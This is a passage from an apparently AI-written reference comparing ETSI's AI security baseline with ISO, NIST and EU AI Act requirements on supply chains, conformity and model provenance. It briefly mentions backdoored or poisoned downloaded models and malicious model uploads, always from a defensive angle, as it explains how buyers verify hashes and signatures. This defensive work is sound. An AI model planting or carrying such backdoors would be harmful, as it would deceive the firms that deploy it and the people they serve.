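The comparison below is this reference's own reading, and ETSI, ISO and NIST have not endorsed it. It covers the six provisions of ETSI's clause on supply chains (5.2.3) and three related provisions on external components (5.1.2-4), external providers (5.1.2-7) and hashes (5.2.4-1.2). It compares them with ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 27001, the December 2025 draft of the Cyber AI Profile, and SP 800-218A, which Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) wrote under the title *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

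The test is whether a firm that did everything in the nearest matching text would also have done what ETSI requires. "Contains" means that the other text includes the whole ETSI requirement. Whether a text is compulsory does not affect the comparison. The comparison leaves out the recommendation in 5.1.2-7 that providers follow the ETSI standard, since no other framework could be expected to include it.

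ISO charges for the full text of its standards, so the 18 ISO results are based on control titles and published summaries. An asterisk marks the four results that seem most likely to change if checked against the full text.

| ETSI requirement | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 27001 | Cyber AI Profile | SP 800-218A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-4: assess the AI-specific risks of external components | **Overlap:** assess AI risks, but not necessarily for each component | **Overlap:** manage supply-chain risks (5.21), but not AI-specific ones in particular | **Overlap:** due diligence before formal relationships (GV.SC-06), which may leave out a free download | **Overlap:** verify and test acquired models, which is only part of due diligence |
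| 5.1.2-7: carry out due diligence on external providers | **Overlap:** check suppliers against the firm's own approach to responsible AI (A.10.3) | **Overlap\*:** manage supplier risks (5.19), perhaps through contract terms alone | **Contains:** due diligence as well as planning (GV.SC-06) | **Overlap:** agree how suppliers will attest to their practices, which is only part of due diligence |
| 5.2.3-1: follow secure software supply chain processes | **Overlap:** covers AI suppliers but leaves technical security to ISO/IEC 27001 | **Contains:** processes for the whole technology supply chain (5.21) | **Contains:** a supply-chain programme with monitoring (GV.SC-01, GV.SC-09) | **Contains:** the document is itself a detailed set of such processes |
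| 5.2.3-2: justify in writing the use of poorly documented or secured components | **Overlap:** a manager accepts the remaining risk but need not explain the choice | **Overlap:** as for ISO/IEC 42001 | **Overlap:** record exceptions (ID.RA-07), if the firm treats the component as one | **Overlap:** keep the reasons for choosing a model (PS.3.1), but not other components |
| 5.2.3-2.1: assess the risks of those components and apply mitigating controls | **Overlap:** assess the risk, but a manager may accept it without a new control | **Overlap:** as for ISO/IEC 42001 | **Overlap:** assess and respond to supplier risks (GV.SC-07), possibly by accepting them | **Overlap:** model the threats (PW.1.1), but a firm may waive a safeguard if it gives reasons |
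| 5.2.3-2.2: share that documentation with End-users | **Overlap\*:** give users the information they need (A.8.2), as the firm judges it | **Unrelated:** the nearest controls deal with suppliers, not disclosure to users | **Overlap:** communicate supplier risks within the organisation (GV.RM-05), but not to consumers | **Unrelated:** keep the reasons in an archive (PS.3.1) |
| 5.2.3-3: re-run evaluations on released models before using them | **Overlap:** verify and validate AI systems (A.6.2.4), with tests the firm chooses | **Overlap:** test security before acceptance (8.29), but not other behaviour | **Overlap:** test jointly with model suppliers (ID.IM-02), but not necessarily before use | **Overlap:** test acquired models before use, but not necessarily by repeating earlier evaluations |
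| 5.2.3-4: tell End-users before updating a model | **Overlap\*:** give users information (A.8.2), with no fixed timing | **Unrelated\*:** control the change (8.32), not its announcement | **Unrelated:** assess and record changes (ID.RA-07) | **Unrelated:** operating a system is out of scope |
| 5.2.4-1.2: release hashes for model components | **Unrelated:** leaves technical controls of this kind to ISO/IEC 27001 | **Unrelated:** set rules for using cryptography (8.24), but not for publishing hashes | **Unrelated:** the buyer checks authenticity (ID.RA-09) | **Overlap:** release hashes or digital signatures, for documentation as well (PS.2.1) |

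The totals are:

| Result | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 27001 | Cyber AI Profile | SP 800-218A | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contains | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Overlap | 8 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 24 |
| Unrelated | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

A retailer that followed all four texts completely could be sure of meeting only two of the nine ETSI requirements, or 22%. In practice it would probably meet more, because several partial matches can add up to a full match. But each of the nine has a link to at least one of the four texts, so a crosswalk that counted every link as a match would show 100%.

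The two fully covered requirements are among the least specific. Almost any serious programme satisfies 5.2.3-1, for example. Other frameworks are less likely to contain a precise duty, such as publishing a hash or giving notice before an update, so a high coverage figure can be a sign of loose drafting.

Whether the provisions on hashes match also depends on the basis of comparison. SP 800-218A recommends that producers provide cryptographic hashes or digital signatures for a model, its components and its documentation. A developer that published only a signature would follow this advice but fail ETSI's requirement to release a hash, if that requirement is read literally. If the provisions were compared by purpose instead, SP 800-218A would contain the ETSI provision, because a signature also lets the recipient verify the file. Coverage by the four texts together would then rise to three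 of the nine provisions.

The same provision is classed as unrelated to the Profile's ID.RA-09, under which a buyer assesses whether software is authentic, because one is a supplier's duty and the other a buyer's. Yet the buyer needs the published hash for that check. For such cases, NIST has a supportive style, which records that one requirement supports another. Scarfone and colleagues recommend the set-theory style mainly for similar documents, such as two editions of one standard, where few pairs only partly overlap. Two-thirds of the pairs here do, so the supportive style would be more useful to a firm planning its work, though it would not show whether following one text can replace following another.

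The result also depends on which document is checked against the other. The Profile contains two of the nine ETSI provisions, but the nine provisions do not fully meet any of the Profile's ten supply-chain outcomes. GV.SC-06 is the closest match, but it requires planning as well as due diligence. None of the nine provisions corresponds to involving suppliers in incident planning (GV.SC-08) or preparing for the end of a contract (GV.SC-10).

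Some provisions don't match because they apply to different parties. ETSI requires the System Operator to justify using a poorly documented model, while the similar advice in SP 800-218A is for those who develop models or build them into software. If a software company builds the assistant and the retailer only runs it, the company's record of why it chose the model does not fulfil the retailer's duty, although the retailer could ask for a copy.

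This comparison covers only nine of ETSI's 72 provisions, and no second expert has reviewed the classifications. All nine are supply-chain duties, many of them specific to AI. ISO/IEC 27001 would probably match ETSI's provisions on access control or incident plans much more closely, because conventional security standards have covered those topics for years.

### Testing two published mappings

Dhiman compares ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act at a higher level. Dhiman extracted their principles, roles, controls and evidence requirements from the official texts, practitioner guides and academic work, then sorted them into eight domains, such as data governance and human oversight. Each domain has a row listing the corresponding parts of the three documents. One row links the Act's supply-chain duties to ISO's supplier controls and to NIST material on integrating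 outside components.

Dhiman does not cover the ETSI baseline. If he did, most of the nine provisions would probably go into that one row. The row has no relationship types, so it would look the same whether ISO's supplier controls contained all of the provisions or none. Readers can use it to find the relevant part of each document, but not to decide which work they can skip.

Dhiman calls the control-level crosswalks now in common use "incomplete and, in places, misleading", because they suggest that the three documents are largely interchangeable. He argues that one control may correspond to several elsewhere, and that the documents define risk differently. A credit-scoring system is high-risk under the EU Act because it appears on a list, but the bank that runs it might use NIST's framework to measure the risk in context and find that little remains. Dhiman would record both results rather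 than average them. He has also published a machine-readable crosswalk meant to trace each control back to its sources, but he has not yet tested the approach in real organisations.

A bolder claim is that every principle of the UK Code, the source of the ETSI baseline, maps to ISO/IEC 42001. As stated, the claim does not specify the type or direction of the relationship, so in NIST's terms it is a concept crosswalk at the level of the Code's 13 principles. At that level it is probably true, because ISO/IEC 42001 covers policy, risk, data, suppliers and the whole life of an AI system, so some part of it will relate to almost any principle.

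The mapping is much less informative at the level of individual requirements. In the comparison above, ISO/IEC 42001 is linked to eight of the nine provisions but contains none of them. Principle 8, for example, maps to ISO/IEC 42001's controls on documentation and data provenance, but a developer could put all of those controls in place without meeting the principle's requirement to publish hashes.

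ETSI's own references do not support the claim either. ETSI does not list ISO/IEC 42001 among its 25 informative references, and it cites ISO/IEC 27001 under only one principle, the one on evaluating threats. For the supply-chain principle, it refers readers to CISA, OWASP and the British and Australian cyber agencies, but not to any ISO or NIST document. Anyone who maps that principle to ISO/IEC 42001 is making their own judgement and should explain it.

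### Why matching words need not mean matching evidence

If the retailer tests a new model before adopting it and writes a report, a crosswalk might list that report as evidence for all four texts, because each includes some form of testing or assessment.

An assessor using the ETSI baseline would need to know that the report covers the exact model the retailer intends to run, so it should include the model file's hash or version number. The assessor would also look for earlier evaluations that the retailer had repeated. If the retailer had written its own questions about refunds and delivery times, even an excellent report might not show any repeated evaluations.

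An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check the retailer's procedure, including whether it had set criteria before the test. The auditor could accept a test the model had failed, as long as the retailer then handled the result as its procedure required.

The Profile's GV.SC-07 covers risks throughout a supplier relationship. The April report is relevant, but by December it provides little evidence of whether the retailer has kept monitoring those risks. No outsider has to check this unless a customer or contract requires it.

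Suppliers' statements raise a similar problem. Booth and colleagues suggest that a buyer and its suppliers agree on who performs each security practice and how each party will attest to its work. They give attestations about the integrity and origin of training data as an example of evidence. A buyer could accept such a statement under a contract based on SP 800-218A. To meet ETSI's due diligence requirement, it would still need a record of its own assessment, because the statement contains only the supplier's claims about itself.

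The frameworks also differ in how binding their requirements are. ETSI says a firm "shall" justify in writing its use of a poorly documented model. The closest advice in SP 800-218A, to keep a record of the reasons for choosing a model, belongs to a task with the lowest of three priority levels. A firm working through that document in order of priority might not have reached this task when an ETSI assessor asks for the justification. ISO's Annex A controls fall between the two, since a firm can omit one if it gives a reason.

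The retailer can avoid some duplicate work if the April report also records the model's hash, the date, the criteria, the source of each test, and who decided to go ahead. These details take minutes to record in April but may be impossible to reconstruct a year later. The report could then support several assessments, though each assessor would still judge it against a different requirement.

### The case for and against one set of requirements

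Dhiman makes the most detailed case for combining work on the different frameworks. He says separate teams often handle ISO certification, risk management under NIST's framework and legal compliance, and end up with separate inventories and risk registers for the same systems. He proposes a single library of controls, each traced to every framework it serves. In his credit-scoring example, a bank uses one set of model documents, bias tests and decision logs for all three purposes.

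The saving is plausible, but Dhiman gives no figures for it and leaves measuring the reduction in duplicated controls and evidence to future work. A large bank with three compliance teams has plenty of duplication to remove, while a ten-person retailer that follows one framework has none.

Another argument is that suppliers would have clearer duties. Booth and colleagues want a shared vocabulary so that buyers can explain their security needs to the companies that produce models and systems. A developer with a hundred customers could then answer one set of questions instead of a hundred variations. This would also help small buyers, who have little power to make a supplier fill in a custom questionnaire. DSIT and most respondents to its consultation also supported a global standard.

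Scarfone and colleagues have the more modest aim of building a single system of linked concepts from many consistent mappings, while keeping the documents separate. A firm could look up how an ISO control relates to a NIST outcome without either body changing its text.

The main danger of a single standard is that it would require only what the existing texts share. If a committee kept only the ETSI requirements that have some link to all four of the other texts, it would keep six of the nine and drop the duties to share the documentation with End-users, give notice of updates and publish hashes. The last of these is probably the easiest of the nine to check. DSIT weakened a proposed duty on AI suppliers for consistency with other frameworks, which shows that the pressure to match them is real.

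A committee could instead keep every requirement, but small firms would then face a much longer list. Booth and colleagues reject a uniform list even for secure development. They describe their document as "not a checklist to follow" and expect each organisation to adapt it according to risk, cost and feasibility, an approach that suits guidance better than a baseline.

Another objection to a single text is that everyone would have to wait for the same committee. An ISO standard takes three years or more, as IsecT noted when it criticised ISO/IEC 27090. With several frameworks, one body can respond to a new attack while the others are still consulting, as Singapore did with its addendum on AI agents. Separate bodies can also be slow, however, as NIST's late overlays show.

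The documents have different legal aims, and better drafting cannot remove that difference. The EU Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, while ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage its use of AI and NIST's framework helps it judge risk in context. Dhiman therefore supports one library of controls inside each organisation but opposes merging the frameworks.

The nine-provision comparison supports that position. Of the 36 pairs, 24 overlap, so the retailer can reuse much of its work, but following another text seldom lets it skip an ETSI requirement. Standards bodies could reduce the duplication by agreeing on what a supplier assessment or a model test report should record, even if they don't agree on a common minimum. The retailer would then write each document once, and ETSI could still require a hash that ISO does not.

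## Does meeting the baseline prove compliance with anything else?

Even if two requirements are identical, a firm that meets one gets official credit for the other only if some authority grants it. No authority appears to have done so for the ETSI baseline. The EU has a procedure for granting such credit, but the European Commission gave the work on AI to other standards bodies. In the UK, part of an earlier ETSI standard on connected household devices did gain legal force, nearly four years after ETSI published it.

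### Three routes to official credit

Presumption of conformity carries the most legal weight. The Commission requests a standard to support a particular law and cites the finished standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. A company that follows the cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, and a regulator who disagrees has to show why. Companies may comply in another way, but then they have to prove their compliance in full.

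Certification relies on an outside body, and the certificate counts only where a law or contract accepts it. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme can create a presumption that a system meets the Act's cybersecurity requirements, if the Official Journal lists the scheme. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not come from such a scheme, so it does not create this presumption.

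Under mutual recognition, two governments accept each other's certificates or labels, so a manufacturer needs only one assessment to sell in both countries.

### What the AI Act requires on cybersecurity

Article 15 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk systems. Suppose the retailer also uses its open-weight model to sort job applications, which is a high-risk use. That system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. It must also resist attempts by outsiders to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses.

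Article 15 lists five AI-specific problems: data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The retailer needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them "where appropriate". Model poisoning means tampering with pre-trained components, so the retailer's duty under the Act covers a backdoor in a downloaded model. But the article contains no tests or pass mark, because legislators left that detail to standards.

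The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 15 unchanged. It postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the additions and deletions in the Act's text.

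A provider that puts a recruitment tool on the market before the December date can keep selling it without meeting the new rules until it significantly changes the design, at which point the full set of duties applies. This gives the provider a reason to put off such changes, including ones that would make the tool more secure.

The amended Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model, tools or other components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The Act is stricter than the ETSI baseline here, because ETSI only recommends that Developers share their documentation. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. If the retailer's language model came from a student on a public hub, the retailer would apparently need a written agreement with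 the student.

If a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the Omnibus also requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing. A cautious provider has good reason to avoid these duties, which it can do by stating clearly that customers must not put its system to high-risk uses.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. No standard supports this duty. According to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. The Commission instead points developers to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

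### How a standard becomes harmonised

The Commission first sends a formal request to one or more of Europe's three recognised standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The bodies asked draft a text, collect comments through their national members and put it to a vote. The Commission then checks the result against its request. The presumption of conformity begins only when the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal.

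National standards bodies approved EN 304 223 as a European Standard, but it is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act because the Commission did not request it. In *AI Act mapping and gap analysis to ETSI workplan*, ETSI (2025) explains that a standards body "cannot simply choose to publish" a harmonised standard. The Commission sent its request for standards on high-risk AI to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, and their joint committee, JTC 21, is doing the work.

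The Commission does not appear to have cited ETSI EN 304 223 in the Official Journal. Estonia's catalogue entry for the standard lists "None" under directives or regulations. The European Parliament's researchers mention only one finished AI Act standard, which covers quality management.

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, in April 2025, and their second, in August 2025. Voting on the quality-management standard closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry for iTeh's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), and publication followed in October. A provider that wants the presumption of conformity should still check that the Commission has cited the standard, because publication comes first.

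The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make these bodies' work more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The draft standard for Article 15

prEN 18282, CEN and CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), may eventually give a presumption of conformity on cybersecurity. It was still a draft in the autumn of 2026. CEN's catalogue lists 27 August 2025 as the date for sending it out for comment (CEN, 2026), but CEN sent it out on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. Germans could comment until 15 July, but they had to pay at least 149.80 euros for the draft (DIN, 2026), whereas the ETSI baseline is free.

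JTC 21 must now address the comments and hold a formal vote. The quality-management draft went out for comment at the end of October 2025 and took about a year to reach publication. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would appear in spring 2027, leaving providers of recruitment tools about seven months to apply it, minus the time the Commission takes to cite it.

The draft follows Article 15 closely. A provider describes how and where its system will run, lists the assets that need protection, identifies weaknesses and threats, decides which risks matter, and then chooses measures. For each of the five problems in the Act, the draft has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling it. A further clause covers generative AI.

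The draft covers testing in much more detail than the ETSI baseline. It has clauses on poisoning resistance, adversarial inputs, leaks of confidential data and red teaming, which DSIT dropped from the UK Code. Another clause deals with acceptance criteria, which may give an assessor a firmer basis for judgment than a supplier's opinion that its tests went well.

If a technique is not "reasonably attainable" for a particular system, the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. CEN and CENELEC also accept that nobody can eliminate every risk.

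In another respect, the draft standard prEN 18282 is narrower than the ETSI baseline, because it leaves out conventional cybersecurity. The provider has to look to other standards for protection against, for example, someone stealing an administrator's password and copying the retailer's model. ETSI covers access control and AI-specific attacks in one document. Meeting prEN 18282 would therefore still leave a firm with gaps under the ETSI baseline, and a firm that met the baseline might not have done the tests in prEN 18282.

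JTC 21 could have linked its draft to EN 304 223 by making it a normative reference, but the draft has no normative references. ETSI had hoped for a link of this kind. In the gap analysis, it notes that its experts can attend JTC 21's meetings and that nothing should stop the committee from citing ETSI's documents.

### What ETSI's gap analysis shows

ETSI published the analysis in May 2025, when the baseline was still a technical specification, and linked each of the 13 principles to articles of the AI Act. It linked seven principles to Article 15, some of them to other articles as well, including Principle 7, on the supply chain, which it also linked to Article 10, on data. ETSI considers its principle on secure design "much more detailed" than the Act.

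The analysis is what NIST calls a concept crosswalk, which shows only that two texts are related. ETSI maps its wider set of documents to the Act, but warns that conforming to one of them does not give complete assurance of meeting the intent of the corresponding article.

The analysis is most useful for showing where ETSI's AI standards offer little. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep their documentation for ten years, and ETSI found nothing in its standards specifically on this. It described metrics for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as a topic "gaining interest". A retailer that relied on the baseline for its recruitment system could therefore delete a document that a regulator is entitled to see, or have no agreed way to measure how secure the system was.

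ETSI suggests a more modest use for the baseline under Article 95, which encourages voluntary codes of conduct for AI. This would suit the customer-service assistant, which probably isn't high-risk. The retailer would gain no presumption of conformity, but it wouldn't need one, because Article 15 doesn't apply to the assistant.

### AI in products under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's security law for commercially supplied hardware and software, which it calls "products with digital elements". Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for recruitment systems.

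The law has no exemption for AI. A software company that sells an assistant like the retailer's as a program customers install must assess the security risks, do due diligence on third-party components, provide security updates and draw up a software bill of materials covering at least the main components. The retailer has none of these duties for an assistant it built for its own staff, because it has not put a product on the market. Purely online services are mostly outside the law too, unless a product needs the service to perform one of its functions.

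Some products will come under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. The Omnibus adds a paragraph to Article 42 of the AI Act that treats a high-risk system as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 if it satisfies the conditions in Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act. The European Parliament and Council explain that this rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act and that they repeated it to make it easier to find.

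The manufacturer must still meet the Cyber Resilience Act's own requirements for the product and for handling vulnerabilities, and its declaration of conformity must show that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. A company that had secured its installer and update server but never considered poisoned training data would have trouble showing that. The rule does not cover accuracy or robustness, and the retailer cannot use it for a recruitment system it keeps in-house.

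In 2025 CEN, CENELEC and ETSI accepted a Commission request for 41 standards to support the Cyber Resilience Act. Some are general, and others cover specific products such as web browsers and password managers. ETSI can produce harmonised standards when the Commission requests them, and it is writing many of the product standards, but EN 304 223 is not one of the 41. A manufacturer can use EN 304 223 to find AI-specific risks for its assessment, but not to claim a presumption of conformity.

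Some EU product laws also let a manufacturer that has applied harmonised standards check its own product instead of paying for an outside assessment. For a product that is also high-risk AI, the amended Article 43 allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until prEN 18282 or an equivalent specification is in place, manufacturers cannot meet this condition for cybersecurity, even if they meet the ETSI baseline.

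### Who checks conformance with the baseline?

A firm can currently declare that it conforms to EN 304 223 without outside approval. ETSI's companion document for assessing conformance, TS 104 216, was still in development in January 2026, according to wired-gov, a British public-sector news site.

ETSI's test specification for household devices gives an idea of what such a document has to include. The manufacturer fills in one form listing the provisions it claims to meet and another describing how the device meets them. The tester then follows a set procedure for each provision to check that the description is adequate and that the device behaves as described.

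To do the same for AI, ETSI would have to settle questions the baseline leaves open, such as what counts as a "well-documented" model. Otherwise, one assessor could pass the retailer and another could fail it on the same evidence.

The value of a self-declaration depends on what happens if it is false. Under EU product law, manufacturers often declare conformity themselves, but they must keep technical documentation, and an authority can inspect it, fine them or take the product off the market. Nobody has these powers over a declaration on EN 304 223. A buyer can partly make up for this by writing the standard into a contract and asking for the supplier's answer to each of the 72 provisions. It can then check the answers that are easy to verify, such as whether the supplier publishes hashes and a vulnerability disclosure policy. If those answers are false, the buyer has good reason to doubt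 the rest.

### How continuous auditing works

An assessment of an AI system can go out of date with the next model update. Another ETSI committee addressed this in TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026). Its method turns each requirement into something a computer can measure repeatedly while the system runs. The requirements can come from any source, including laws, standards and customer contracts.

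ETSI's main example is an invented company whose assistant reads support tickets and drafts replies, much as the retailer's does.

| Step | What happens | In ETSI's example |
|---|---|---|
| A0: scoping | The company writes down the requirements | No readable personal data in outputs or logs |
| A1: operationalisation | It turns each requirement into a measure with a threshold | Personal data in no more than 0.5% of outputs and log entries |
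| A2: evidence gathering | Software collects data on a schedule and after changes | A scan every week and at each deployment |
| A3: analysis | Software compares the result with the threshold | 0.3%, a pass |
| A4: reporting | Software updates the system's status and links to the evidence | "Conformant" |
| A5: follow-up | The company corrects any failure, and the next cycle checks the correction | Nothing to correct |

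The method improves on an annual visit because a scan would run on the day the retailer replaced its model. Each result is also linked to a requirement, so an outsider can see why the software reported a pass.

However, the report is only as good as its threshold, and in the example the company's own engineers decided that 0.5% was acceptable. An assistant that wrote 10,000 summaries could put personal data in 30 of them (0.3%) and still pass. The true number might be higher, because the scan counts only the names, addresses and phone numbers it recognises. ETSI's sample report lists Article 15 of the AI Act among its references, but "conformant" here means that the system met the company's own target, which a regulator might not consider strict enough.

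In a second example, a forecasting model fails a check because its incoming sales data no longer resembles its training data. The company's index of this drift reaches 0.27, above the limit of 0.20. The software marks the system as temporarily non-conformant and records a plan to retrain the model on recent data within about a week. Retraining is sensible if shoppers have changed their habits. But if an attacker has been feeding false orders into the system, it would build the attack into the model, so somebody has to find out the cause first.

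The provider may review the report and record its compliance status itself, or give an outside assessor access to the report and evidence. A certification body can also use either kind of assessment to issue what ETSI calls a "living certificate", which it could renew or withdraw automatically as new data arrives. The provider is responsible for supplying honest evidence, and the certifier for judging it correctly. But the evidence comes from the provider's own systems, so a dishonest provider, or an intruder who controlled its logs, could falsify it to keep the certificate valid.

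Some provisions of the baseline would suit this method well. Software could check every hour that the model in use has the same hash as the one the retailer approved, but it could not judge whether the retailer's written reason for using an undocumented model was good.

Small firms would struggle to prepare for continuous auditing. ETSI requires monitoring infrastructure, staff who understand both AI and auditing, an AI literacy programme and a named owner for each system's risks. Firms also have to buy the three ISO standards that TS 104 008 lists as its normative references. ETSI acknowledges that the AI Act does not require continuous auditing, but expects future harmonised standards to require it.

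### The precedent of household devices

The UK and ETSI went through a similar process to develop EN 303 645, the standard for consumer "internet of things" devices such as cameras, doorbells and smart speakers.

| Stage | Household devices | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary UK code | October 2018 | January 2025 |
| ETSI technical specification | February 2019 | April 2025 |
| European Standard | June 2020 | December 2025 |
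| ETSI test specification | August 2021 | In development in January 2026 |
| First recognition agreement with Singapore | October 2021 | None known |
| UK law in force | April 2024 | None |

ETSI took less than 11 months to get from the UK code to the European Standard for AI, compared with 20 months for devices. The test specification for devices came 14 months after the European Standard, so the wait for an AI one is not unusual so far. The same interval for AI would end in February 2027. If a UK law on AI security took as long to follow the code as the law on devices did, it would arrive in the summer of 2030.

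The UK made only a small part of the device standard binding. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022, and its security rules took effect on 29 April 2024. The rules ban universal default passwords and require manufacturers to publish a way to report security flaws and to state how long a device will receive security updates. A manufacturer that meets the matching provisions of EN 303 645 counts as complying with them, which is similar to the EU's presumption of conformity. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

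When the EU made cybersecurity compulsory for many radio-connected devices from August 2025, the Commission cited the EN 18031 series, which CEN and CENELEC had written to support that law, rather than ETSI's general baseline, EN 303 645. EN 304 223 and prEN 18282 now seem to be in much the same position, since the first is a general ETSI baseline and the second is being written to support a specific law.

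Singapore used EN 303 645 to get its device labels recognised abroad. Its Cyber Security Agency started a four-level labelling scheme in October 2020, then signed recognition agreements with Finland in October 2021, Germany in October 2022 and South Korea in October 2024. The Finnish and German labels also draw on EN 303 645, but Singapore treats the Finnish label as equal to its level 3 and the German one as equal to its level 2. The shared standard made agreement easier, but officials still had to compare how strictly each country tested.

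AI already has some of the conditions that helped with devices. It has a free European Standard that grew out of a government code, and cyber agencies in several countries, including Singapore and South Korea, have signed joint advice on the subject. But no two countries have national labels based on the standard, and there is no common way to test for them.

The product itself is a bigger difference. A tester can check a new camera for a default password in minutes, and the result should be the same for every camera of that model. The retailer's assistant depends on a combination of model, fine-tuning data, tools and settings that nobody else has, and any of them may change next week.

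Deciding whom to regulate is also harder. UK law puts duties on the manufacturers, importers and distributors of devices, but not on the people who buy them. The ETSI baseline also puts duties on System Operators, which may have no product on the market. A narrow law could still work. Parliament could require AI developers to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy and hashes for their models. Inspectors could check both remotely, although neither duty would stop a developer from releasing a model with a backdoor.

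### Uptake and effect

There are no published figures on how many organisations follow EN 304 223. ETSI keeps no register of them, and an organisation can follow the standard without telling anyone.

Device makers were slow to follow the UK's voluntary code. One of its easiest requirements to meet is having a public way to report security flaws. Surveys for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, found that 9.7% of manufacturers had one in 2018. The share had risen to only 27.1% by 2022, four years after the UK published the code, even though the government had said it would legislate.

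The evidence on ordinary software supply chains is better. For *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption by Software Organizations* (2025), Williams and Migues interviewed 61 practitioners at nine organisations that were already trying to reduce supply chain risks. They asked which security tasks, from a list combining existing frameworks, each organisation had adopted. The most widely adopted tasks were older practices that the organisations had in place before they focused on the supply chain. The organisations were at an early stage of adopting tasks that guard against attacks through outside components or the build process.

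The study covered only nine organisations, and they were probably ahead of most others because all of them had a programme for this work. It was not about AI, but the weak areas it found matter for AI because the attackers who compromised LiteLLM in 2026 got in through its build process. A ten-person retailer has probably not started on this problem, given that organisations with dedicated programmes had only begun.

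*Closing the Chain* (Hamer et al., 2025) used 106 reports on the SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils incidents to examine which tasks recommended by security frameworks would have countered each attack technique. Many tasks would have helped, and basic ones such as access control and monitoring ranked high. But the frameworks had gaps, and a company that carried out every recommended task would still have been vulnerable.

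The most direct evidence on outcomes comes from Cyber Essentials, a UK certification scheme for basic measures such as firewalls, updates and access control. According to the UK government, organisations with these controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. The controls' own effect may be much smaller, because firms that seek a certificate are likely to be more careful in other ways. The figure also covers everyday attacks on office computers, not poisoned models.

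Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for the ETSI baseline. A researcher would need to know which organisations follow it, and how many compromises they and similar organisations that don't follow it suffer. Backdoors make compromises especially hard to count, because a firm may run a compromised model for years without finding out.

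## Can a buyer trace a third-party AI component?

When researchers announce that a model has a backdoor, a firm has to find out whether it runs that model or something built on it. The retailer would start with the file it downloaded from the hub. It would need to know whether this is the file the supplier released, who the supplier is, how the supplier made the model, and what the model contains. People often use "provenance" to cover all four questions, but each needs its own tool. A buyer can usually answer the first and sometimes the second. The answers to the other two depend mostly on what the supplier is willing to disclose.

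### Is this the released file?

The developer runs the model file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 64-character string, and publishes the string. The retailer runs the same function on its download and compares the results. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same string, so a match shows that the two files are identical.

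The check is only as reliable as the retailer's source for the published hash. Hugging Face displays a hash beside each large file, but an intruder who could replace the file there might also replace the hash. A hash on the developer's own website is safer. ETSI requires developers to release hashes but does not specify where.

A hash also has to cover everything in the download, which may include settings and Python code along with the weights. Converting a model to another file format changes its hash, even when the conversion is honest. Many people run models in GGUF, a format suited to personal computers, and volunteers often do the converting, so the retailer can confirm only that it has the volunteer's file. These conversions are common. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports 226,310 GGUF repositories on the hub.

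### Who released it?

A digital signature ties a file to a key or an account. Sigstore, a free signing service for software, adds a public log, and the Open Source Security Foundation released a tool in April 2025 that uses it for models. It works as follows:

1. The developer's tool hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the results.
2. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as a company email address. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account for a few minutes.
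3. The tool signs the list with the temporary key.
4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, where nobody can quietly delete or alter an entry.
5. The retailer hashes its own download, checks the signature and the log entry, and compares the signer's account with the one it expected.

A buyer can easily skip comparing the signer's account with the developer's. If the retailer wanted Alibaba's Qwen and the signature belongs to a stranger's email address, the signature may be valid even though the model is fake. Alibaba could also search the log for signatures it never made, but it would find a stolen account only after the thief had used it.

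A signature doesn't protect against an attacker inside the supplier's release process. The retailer also can't tell from a signature whether the signer is trustworthy. If the student who uploaded the model signs every version, the retailer learns only that the same account published them all.

### How did the supplier make it?

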